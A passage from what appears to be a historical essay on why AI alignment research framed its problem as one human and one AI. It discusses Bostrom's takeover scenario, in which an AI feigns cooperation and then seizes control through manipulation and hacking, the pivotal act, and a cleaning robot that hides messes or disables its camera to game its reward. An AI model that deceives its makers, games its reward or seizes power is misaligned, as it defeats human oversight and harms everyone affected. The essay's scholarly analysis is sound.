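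### Copying, theft and trade

The formula assumes that the follower never learns anything from the leader. If rivals can copy each advance after a delay, the delay replaces *L*. With a delay of two weeks, the leader is 3% more capable than its rivals if capability doubles every year, and four times as capable if it doubles every week. Leaks therefore keep rivals close only if the delay shrinks as research speeds up. Rivals also need enough hardware to run what they copy.

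Bostrom thought that a rival who closely monitored the leader might still need months to change its approach. A reader of Grace's post objected that somebody with the leader's code could run it. Daniel Filan answered that the rival might take a while to admit that its own technology would not win, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. Both could plausibly cause some delay, but a well-funded government could prepare for them.

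Trade usually spreads a technology. Christiano pointed out that a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it, so a small group with a good invention normally sells or leases it. Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who would have been unwise to keep it secret and try to gain power alone. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how an AI takeoff might distribute power, adds that renting out an AI can have the same effect as selling it, since rich rivals could hire the AI to help build their own. The leader would avoid this only if it gained more by keeping its AI for itself. It could then stop maximizing income and put all of the AI's work into self-improvement.

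One participant in the reading group suggested that an AI project could also steal wealth, and do so faster than the world economy creates it. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He gave more weight to a different exception, a sudden change in what counts as valuable. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research capacity abruptly became worth more than everything else.

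Christiano argued that anyone who expects a decisive advantage has to explain why AI should differ from technologies that spread. Bostrom stressed one unusual feature, an abrupt jump in productivity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise identifies a rapid takeoff as his major argument for a decisive advantage, because it leaves institutions no time to respond. The disagreement continues. RAND, an American research organization, contrasts the view that early advantages from AGI erode with the view that the leader entrenches itself, and criticizes the debate for often relying on competing intuitions.

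### From an advantage to a singleton

In chapter 6, Bostrom described how an AI could use its lead. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists six abilities that he called *superpowers*: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. In his scenario, people build an AI to improve itself, and it comes to do most of that work. It uses this skill to acquire the other abilities, pretends to cooperate while it prepares, and then acts openly.

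An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so no two rivals can have the same one. If several AIs are about equally good at hacking, none has the hacking superpower, however easily each could break into a computer that humans defend. The scenario therefore depends on the lead that chapter 5 was meant to establish.

Bostrom also defined a threshold that a set of abilities passes if a patient, prudent singleton with those abilities and no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. He thought humanity's abilities already pass it. Because the definition assumes no opponents, it describes what a singleton could do after winning control and doesn't show that winning control is easy.

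The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence brings a matching increase in power. Bostrom had pointed out that human brains are only somewhat larger than those of other apes, yet this small enlargement gave humans enormous power. Davis answered that the much larger growth of brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He thought a superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, with far more intelligence but no matching increase in power.

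The historical precedents are only partial. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cautions that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Members of Grace's group discussed whether the United States could have taken over the world with its first atomic bombs. One thought it could have, but another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace noted that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group within it would have found domination hard. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are closer to the case of a small group, though disease and local allies contributed much to the Spanish victories. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought the role of local allies made the conquests a better precedent, because an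 AI could also win by finding human allies.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of humans to turn its advantage into a singleton, partly because it might be less averse to risk. A government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably hold back, but an AI that cared only about the expected result might take the gamble. An AI could also avoid the disloyalty that threatens any human conspiracy.

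In chapter 5, Bostrom also thought that a successful project could be quite small if most of the necessary ideas were already public, and that a government that saw an intelligence explosion coming might take the project over. In either case, a small group or a single state would give the AI its first instructions, which partly explains how one dominant AI could lead to one principal. But Bostrom distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it, so a small team could answer to a large public. In chapter 13, where he discussed what goals to give a superintelligence, he devoted a section to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is supposed to reflect the wishes of all humankind.

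Grace added that the most capable AI in the world need not be a single actor. Its maker might sell copies to many organizations, which would each adapt them to their own goals. Together, the copies could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. She called this the usual outcome for a new technology.

### A world in which no one wins

Bostrom gave about a tenth of the book to multipolar scenarios. According to *Superintelligence 17*, which covers the first part of the chapter on them, he thought a multipolar world might arise naturally or because people chose it for safety. He also noted that it is harder to analyse, since a forecaster has to know how the agents interact as well as what they want. Anyone who expects a singleton can ignore those interactions, so the forecast of a dominant AI makes it sufficient to study one AI, which is also the more convenient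 case.

His prediction about wages assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little, and the law protects property strongly. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes. If a digital worker does the same job for one euro an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person much more, even where a person needs five euros an hour to live. Humans who owned capital could still live well on the income from it, which is why the assumption about property matters so much.

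The digital workers may be no better off. Bostrom applied the economist Thomas Malthus's principle that population grows until there is barely enough to live on. Human populations take decades to do this, but the owner of a digital mind can copy it as quickly as a file. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody profits from making another, and the extra workers push wages down to the running cost. Bostrom also asked whether maximally efficient work would be enjoyable, and whether the minds that did it would be conscious at all. A multipolar world could therefore contain a vast population and very little that anyone would value, even if each AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

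He thought such a world might not be stable. A second technological leap could give one power the lead that the first had not. Groups of copies with the same goals could act as "superorganisms" and benefit from their size, or the competing powers could unite by treaty. *Paths to singleton* goes further, arguing that such a world can become a singleton but a singleton cannot change back, because it would have both the motive and the ability to suppress rivals. This makes a singleton look likely given enough time, but the argument depends on no singleton ever breaking up from within.

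Much of the book's discussion of control would still apply if there were many AIs. A company with one AI among thousands could use any of the methods Bostrom considered, such as confining the AI, setting tripwires that shut it down, and shaping its motives. But the forecast of a single winner raises the stakes of each attempt. If the first superintelligence can prevent every later correction, its makers have to get its goals right the first time, whereas one faulty AI among many equals might do only local damage. *Paths to singleton* accordingly ties the choice between putting values first, as Yudkowsky did, and putting institutions first, as Hanson did, to whether one AI takes over or many share power.

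### Many teams and one winning AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published the year before *Superintelligence*, presents a formal model in which many developers race to build a single winning system. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

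A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety. Suppose one of them lowers it slightly, by *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting somebody else win. But it already had a chance of 1/*n* of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

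*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or, if that is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. More teams and greater enmity therefore make the winner less careful, and a greater role for skill makes it more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

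| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, information about the teams' capabilities unexpectedly increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. If all capabilities are known, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A large lead, which in Bostrom's argument could let one project dominate everyone, here lets that project be careful without losing the race. Reducing the number of teams usually helps too, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

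The model is built on the assumption that the first AI decides everything. Second place is worth nothing in itself, and no team can recover after another team's disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024) later argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that this kind of assumption undermines the case for racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it raises the risk of war between great powers, because each has reason to fear for its survival if another wins. They thought racing would also raise the risks of losing control of the AI and of weakening liberal democracy.

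The model of Armstrong and colleagues includes many people with conflicting aims, but it represents their conflict only by the number *e*. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could lower the danger by building trust, agreeing on common aims or merging. The equations treat a merger only as a reduction in *n*, the number of teams, but a merger also turns two rival single/single projects into one multi/single project, whose partners have to agree on what their shared AI should do.

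## 2014–2017: what the first research agendas and grants assumed

A few months after Bostrom's book came out, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, turned its worries about superintelligence into a list of technical problems, which it announced on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Over the next eighteen months, two other groups wrote their own lists for a wider audience of AI researchers. If the forecast of one dominant AI produced the one-human, one-AI framing, that forecast should appear among the reasons these researchers gave for choosing their problems.

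### One system and its operators

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. All three questions concern a single agent. But they defined a smarter-than-human system as aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, without specifying whom the system acts for.

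They mention whom the AI serves only when they discuss how it could learn what to value. They write that the AI has to act on "the preferences of its operators". In a footnote they add "or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures", and say that the learning problem needs a solution in any case. An AI that learns from scenes of happy people, labelled good, and of suffering people, labelled bad, might fill the world with simple animatronic figures that imitate happiness. As with Yudkowsky's smiley faces, this could happen no matter whom the AI serves.

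Soares and Fallenstein's remedy, however, depends on how many operators the AI has. They wanted the AI to notice which questions its training had left open and ask its operators. Several operators may disagree, and Soares and Fallenstein did not discuss what the AI should do then.

Soares and Fallenstein also warned that operators with total control of a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power, and urged designers to consider the interests of all humanity or perhaps of all sentient life. For them, as for Yudkowsky in 2004, the prospect of one extremely powerful AI was a reason to want more principals. But they set these questions aside as philosophical. Critch and Krueger later noted that their agenda does not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders.

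The agenda cites Good and Bostrom on the intelligence explosion. Contrary to what the common account would suggest, it concludes that if early smarter-than-human systems can do much of the remaining research, people should concentrate on the parts they cannot safely hand over. One such part is *corrigibility*, the property that an AI accepts correction, because people should not trust that research to an AI that has a motive to deceive its makers. Soares and Fallenstein also looked for problems that few others were studying and where people could make progress immediately. They thought methods for proving that programs work correctly were crucial, but left them out because many researchers were already working on them.

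They did not argue that only one AI would matter, but a reader can infer that they thought so from their heavy reliance on Bostrom's book and the power they expected a superintelligence to have. Yet the three questions would be just as urgent if ten laboratories were each about to build a superintelligence. Another possible explanation for the focus on one agent, which they also did not state, is that they preferred neglected problems, and economists and computer scientists had studied interacting agents for decades.

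### From humanity's wishes to a single task

In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky put growing weight on a much more modest kind of AI than one that carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope so that the AI can complete it with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Design a vaccine against this virus" meets this condition, but "make people as healthy as possible" does not, because the AI could always do more with another laboratory. Bostrom had called an AI that follows orders a *genie* and one that pursues long-term goals on its own a *sovereign*. An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated volition would be a sovereign.

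A task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe, partly because it can question its user before and during the task. It also needs to understand less about human values, because its operators decide which tasks are worth doing. The operators are therefore its principal in a much stronger sense than humanity was under the 2004 proposal, in which nobody gave the AI orders.

By itself, an AI that completes limited tasks does nothing about other people's AIs. Yudkowsky's answer was the *pivotal act*, an action that stops others from building dangerous AI. The operators might, for instance, order their AI to give them the means to shut down unsafe AI projects while disturbing the rest of the world as little as possible. The argument for such an act runs roughly as follows:

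1. One project, or a few, will build AGI before the others.
2. Within a few months or years, many more groups will have it, and at least one of them will destroy the world by running a system it cannot control.
3. No action that people could take without AGI would prevent this, so the leaders must use their AGI to do it.
4. They should choose the least dangerous action that is sufficient, and the AI that is easiest to align for that purpose.
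5. An AI that follows a limited order is easier to align than one that works out what humanity wants.

The conclusion is that the first project should build an AI that obeys its own operators. Here an expectation about who will lead does help narrow the principal from all of humanity to a small group. The lead gives the operators a brief chance to act before the other projects catch up. Without that deadline, they could wait until they knew how to build an AI that serves everybody.

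The narrowing comes from the fifth step, which is about difficulty. In 2004, Yudkowsky expected one system to determine the future and wanted it to serve all of humanity. He still argued for a local intelligence explosion in 2013, so his forecast had stayed much the same and cannot by itself explain why he shifted his emphasis from humanity to a few operators. His lower estimate of what the first builders could safely achieve explains the shift better.

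The argument also differs from the common account in that it assumes there will be many AI projects. Their number is the main danger, and the operators have to make one project dominant, much as Good had wanted one oracle to prevent conflict between several. The argument does not require a single principal, since several leading developers, or the states that regulate them, could agree on the same act and carry it out together. That would make it a multi/single problem.

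A pivotal act is meant to benefit everyone, even though only a few people order it. But operators who can shut down every rival project could also give their AI a second, more selfish order. Soares and Fallenstein's warning about total control applies to these operators, as does Yudkowsky's own 2004 view that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

The early agendas offer little evidence that the wider field came to assume one principal by this route. Soares and Fallenstein already wrote of "operators" in 2014, but they did not appeal to a pivotal act, and they left open whether an AI should serve all humans rather than its operators.

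### Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Some of the same people had meanwhile worked on a problem with two AIs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 2 and the cooperator gets less than 1. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way both get 1.

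Yudkowsky and Fallenstein were among the co-authors. In their version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose. Earlier researchers had found a simple program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works, but Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other without end.

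Barasz and colleagues used a program called *FairBot*, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they cooperate. It applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for proving statements, that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

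Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If a proof of *P* exists, each FairBot will find that its opponent cooperates, and will therefore cooperate too. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
2. The formal system can prove the first step, because it follows from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *P*.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

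The two programs need not be identical or even written in the same programming language. If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore gains nothing by switching to defection, which is why *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses a pair of FairBots as an example of a stable outcome.

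FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. Real programs cannot search through proofs without limit, and Critch extended the cooperation result to programs with bounded resources.

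The result shows that expecting a dominant AI did not prevent people from studying several. Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of that expectation, worked on the problem with Christiano, who doubted that one AI would dominate. The paper came out almost a year before MIRI's agenda, so it can't have been a later correction.

It is weaker evidence about alignment, because no human principal appears in the game. The programs' payoffs are fixed in advance, whereas Ana and Ben's assistants would first have to learn what Ana and Ben want. The research also grew out of puzzles about how one agent should choose when another can predict its choice, so Soares and Fallenstein discussed the result under decision theory. They acknowledged in a footnote that two programs playing against each other are a matter for game theory, but they wanted a procedure that finds the best action for a given agent in any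 environment. They treated other AIs as part of the environment of the one AI they wanted to align.

### Many systems, but an undefined "we"

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, organized a conference in January 2015 and an open letter to interest mainstream AI researchers in safety. The letter collected more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in a magazine in 2015, set out the research that the letter called for.

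"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses many AI systems, including self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and trading programs. Russell and colleagues expected networked systems to need ways of judging which others to trust. They also asked how an AI should account for correlations between its own behaviour and that of other agents, and cited a workshop version of the FairBot result.

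"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and that, in the long run, their values should match "our own". Its technical sections don't explain whose wishes count if "we" disagree. The question comes up in the section on law and ethics, which asks how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and whether national standards should settle such trade-offs. Critch and Krueger later judged that this section could be read as dealing with several stakeholders.

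The single principal may also have entered technical work through this division of labour. If lawyers, philosophers and politicians decide what an AI should do, engineers can treat their decision as the wish of one principal. Russell and colleagues didn't propose this explicitly, but the way they organised their article makes it easy to adopt. This approach works only if the decision covers the cases the AI will meet. A legislature can set some rules in advance, such as a speed limit, but it cannot anticipate every request that two users of an assistant might disagree about.

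Nothing in the article by Russell and colleagues depends on a dominant AI. They quoted a panel of AI researchers that had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They also offered some support for the idea that the one-human, one-AI framing came from machine learning. The theoretical guarantees then available for learning systems mostly covered unrealistic cases, such as single-agent reinforcement learning with simple designs and full information about the environment.

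### What the 2015 grants paid for

The institute then funded research of this kind, mostly with money from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, it gave priority to work that would keep AI beneficial even if AI became far more capable than it was then. This priority invited applicants to think about advanced AI without specifying how many systems to expect. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winners from almost 300 proposals.

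The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises the winning projects, which makes it possible to count how many dealt with several agents or principals. The count covers the 32 of 37 grants that funded research projects. The other five paid for a policy research centre led by Bostrom and for conferences and education. A project counts as central if a main subject of its summary or accompanying technical abstract is how several AI systems interact or how to combine the judgements or wishes of several parties. It counts as partial if these appear only as one aim or method among others. Attackers who try to fool a system do not count as its principals, and an AI's improved successors do not count as other agents.

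| Recipient | Several agents or principals in the project | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| David Parkes | Rules under which many AIs with different owners produce good results together | Central |
| Francesca Rossi | Joint decisions by groups of people and machines | Central |
| Adrian Weller | AI agents that police other AI agents | Central |
| Michael Wellman | Trading programs whose interactions could destabilize financial markets | Central |
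| Vincent Conitzer | The theory of collective choice, as a tool for weighing moral considerations | Partial |
| Benja Fallenstein | Cooperation between agents, alongside several other topics | Partial |
| Manuela Veloso | Coordination of several reasoning agents, within a project on robots that explain their decisions | Partial |

By this rule, four of the 32 projects were centrally about several agents or principals, three were partly about them, and 25 were not. Many of the others dealt with software verification, forecasting, liability or taxation, where the distinction between one and several hardly arises, so not all of them were about one AI and one person. Christiano's project was a clear single/single case, since he wanted a system to do what its human operator would have done if consulted. The institute itself counted three projects on teaching AI systems human preferences by observing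 behaviour, about as many as were centrally about several agents or principals.

Parkes justified his project with a forecast. He envisioned "a massive number of AIs" with many different owners, and concluded that economists' methods for designing markets and other institutions would be needed. By his account, then, expecting many AIs led him to study many, just as expecting a single AI is said to have led to the one-human, one-AI framing. However, Parkes already specialized in designing such institutions, so his training may explain both the forecast and the project. Wellman didn't need a forecast, because algorithms already dominated trading in many financial assets.

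### A cleaning robot without a superintelligence

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues presented the one-AI problem without relying on superintelligence. Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI, and Christiano was again a co-author. They wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They defined an accident as a case where a human designer has an objective in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

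Their main example is a fictional robot that cleans an office, which could go wrong in five ways:

- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It covers up a mess, or switches off its own camera, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It throws away somebody's phone because it cannot keep asking people what belongs to them.
- It tries out a new mopping technique on an electrical outlet.
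- It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents, but Amodei and colleagues left out the earlier forecasts because "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They chose the robot "for concreteness". The reasons they gave were about convenience, which fits the view that researchers begin with the simplest case. Those reasons show that the one-AI problem could attract researchers in 2016 without a forecast of a dominant AI, but cannot establish where the problem came from, since Amodei and colleagues knew and cited Bostrom's book.

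The example also may not be a one-human problem, since the designer, the owner of the vase and the person who left a phone on the floor could be three different people. Amodei and colleagues recognized this in a paragraph headed "Multi-Agent Approaches". They wrote that the reason to avoid side effects is that they can harm others, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes. Ideally, they wrote, the robot would understand the interests of all the people and machines around it.

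One of the simpler remedies considered was to penalize the robot for any difference between the present state of the office and its state when the robot started. The robot would then resist every change, including those that other agents make. Two robots that followed this rule but started at different times could keep undoing each other's work.

Amodei and colleagues pointed to the assistance game, then a new idea, as a method that takes other people's interests into account. They thought practical systems of this kind were still a long way off. The model also included only one human, so it left out most of the people in the office.

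## 2016–2020: assistance games with one human and one robot

The assistance game, which Amodei and colleagues had mentioned as a new idea, states the single/single problem mathematically. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). One of them, Stuart Russell, was the first author of the research priorities that the Future of Life Institute had promoted.

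Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method Russell had worked on since 1998. The learner watches someone's behaviour and works out which reward they are pursuing, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. They saw two flaws in using this method to align a robot. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might conclude that it should want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot would learn more if it could ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

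The game that avoids both flaws has these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a parameter *θ* that describes what the human wants, and that only the human can see
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state, actions and *θ*
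- a starting distribution over states and values of *θ*, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

The game starts in a random state with a random value of *θ*. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. They receive the same reward, but the robot cannot observe it directly. The robot always aims to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns about *θ*. Teaching by the human and learning by the robot both raise the shared reward, so neither behavior has to be built in.

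### What the shared reward makes easier

Games in which two players each have private information are usually very hard to solve, even if the players are on the same team, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen. In the worst case, the computing time for general methods grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper's first theorem shows that an assistance game is much easier to solve.

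The game can be restated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not *θ*. Before each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that covers every value of *θ*, such as "make paperclips if *θ* is above 0.5, and staples otherwise". The human looks at *θ* and follows the rule, and the coordinator uses the resulting action to update its beliefs about *θ*. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of *θ*. Any pair of strategies in the original game has a counterpart here that earns the same reward. It also follows that the robot can act optimally by keeping track of only the present state and its current beliefs about *θ*.

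The simpler problem can still be enormous. If the human has three actions and *θ* has ten possible values, the coordinator already has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step.

The argument needs the players to share a reward, since otherwise the coordinator would have no single reward to maximize. Adding a second human with different wishes would therefore break it. The argument would still hold with a second robot that had the same reward and saw what the first robot saw, because the coordinator would only have to issue one more instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not draw this comparison, but it shows that the mathematics is a strong reason to study one human and hardly any reason to study only one robot.

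### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of *θ* equally likely. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

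The robot learns nothing more after the human's move, so it should act as if *θ* were equal to *m*, the mean of *θ* under its updated beliefs. By that estimate, 90 paperclips are worth 90*m*, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − *m*), and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should make 90 paperclips if *m* is above 5/9, 90 staples if *m* is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

A human who ignores the robot compares 2*θ* for two paperclips, 2(1 − *θ*) for two staples and 1 for one of each, so she makes one of each only if *θ* is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this behavior sees two paperclips, it concludes that *θ* is above 0.5 and makes 90 more. If it sees one of each, it concludes that *θ* is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

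A human who thinks ahead includes the robot's response in her comparison:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92*θ* |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *θ*) |

Making one of each is best when 51 is more than both 92*θ* and 92(1 − *θ*), which means *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. For example, with *θ* = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would earn her 1.02 immediately, compared with 1 for making one of each, but the robot would then make 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 at first but earns 51 in total.

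The robot's best response stays the same once it knows that she thinks ahead. Her choice of one of each now means that *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each. Her choice differs from her immediate preference, but it doesn't mislead the robot, because the robot knows that she is thinking ahead.

In this game, teaching adds only about 0.27 to a reward of 69, averaged over all values of *θ*. The advantage was clearer in a simulation where a robot learned to navigate a grid from a demonstration. An ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who wanted to teach visited both of the grid's good spots. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teaching demonstrations did better on all three of the researchers' measures.

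### Where the two-player model came from

The sources that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named help explain why the model has two players. They began with a 1960 warning by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener's "we" is as vague as the one in the 2015 open letter, so the model's single human did not come from him.

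Inverse reinforcement learning is a more likely source, since it typically infers one reward function from one person's behaviour. Another is the economics of employment, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that an employee has aims of their own, whereas a robot goes wrong only because its principal cannot fully describe what they want. They also discussed a 2014 model by Alan Fern and co-authors, in which a digital assistant tries to infer its user's goal. That model already had one user and one assistant, and it addressed an everyday problem.

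They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* once, to support the statement that solving alignment matters for the long-term future of AI and humanity. The same sentence mentions short-term benefits for usable AI systems. Their acknowledgements list the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but also a US defence research agency and a Berkeley centre for self-driving technology. Worry about powerful AI probably brought the problem attention and money, but it does not explain why the model has one human. The paper does not argue that one AI will dominate.

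The first sentence of the paper's abstract is about aligning a robot with "the humans in its environment", yet the formal definition has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave no reason for the change, but they did remark that it would be interesting to extend the model to a robot that serves a group of humans who may have competing objectives. They had seen the larger problem and left it for later, as we would expect if they had started with the simplest case. The evidence therefore favours inheritance and simplicity over the forecast of a dominant AI, at least for this model. It is not conclusive, because people who knew Bostrom's book might have shared his forecast without saying so.

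### A second human

A small extension of the office-supplies example, not in the 2016 paper, shows what a second human changes. Suppose the robot asks Ana and Ben how much they value paperclips and then maximizes the sum of their rewards. Ana's true *θ* is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2, so together they value a paperclip at 1.1 and a staple at 0.9. If both are honest, 90 paperclips are worth 99, 90 staples are worth 81, and 50 of each are worth 100. The robot therefore makes 50 of each, and each person's reward is 50.

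Now Ana claims that her *θ* is 1.0. The robot calculates that 90 paperclips would be worth 108 to Ana and Ben together, so it makes them. The paperclips are actually worth 81 to Ana and 18 to Ben. Ana has gained 31 at Ben's expense, and their total has fallen from 100 to 99. Any claim above about 0.91 would have had the same effect, and the robot could hardly have detected so small an exaggeration.

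A lie can also cause a larger drop in the total. If Ben's true *θ* is 0.45, honesty leads to 90 paperclips, worth 81 to Ana and 40.5 to Ben. Ben would rather have 50 of each, which he can get by claiming 0.2. He then gains 9.5 and Ana loses 31. This problem does not arise in a game with one human, because the robot has the same objective as the human and misleading it could only hurt her.

Two of the researchers behind CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, later co-wrote a paper on this extension, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020). It says that real AI systems "do not fit this one human, one AI paradigm", and gives recommendation systems, self-driving cars and parole algorithms as examples. It calls the older setting appealing because the robot and the human share the same goal. That is a reason of convenience, and it is the closest thing to an explanation of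 the one-human assumption from people who helped establish it. However, it is a later comment on the field as a whole and doesn't record what they thought in 2016.

Fickinger and colleagues called a method for combining people's wishes *straightforward* if everyone always has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The sum of claimed rewards fails this test. If Ben's *θ* is 0.45, he should claim a low number when Ana claims a high one, and a high number when she claims a low one. They applied a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from demonstrations. If people care little about the demonstrations themselves compared with what the robot does later, only two kinds of deterministic method are straightforward:

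- The robot chooses between just two possible outcomes.
- One person decides alone.

The theorem implies that a robot nobody can have any reason to mislead has to obey one person, as in the single-principal case, unless there are only two possible outcomes or the method uses chance. A version for methods that use chance permits only lotteries over similar arrangements, such as drawing a name and letting that person choose.

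Fickinger and colleagues also tested manipulation in a simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares. Two simulated people each gave the robot one demonstration, and the robot pooled the demonstrations and applied a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The squares had three features, which the second person weighted at 0.9, 1 and 0. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first cared only about the first feature, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the first cared only about the third feature.

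In a second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that for a common type of learning method, which tries to match the average of the demonstrations, a computer can easily work out how a person should misrepresent what they want to get a better result. Suppose Ana wants the robot to spend 10 minutes in the kitchen, and Ben's demonstration includes 2. She should demonstrate 18, because the average is then 10. They compared this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

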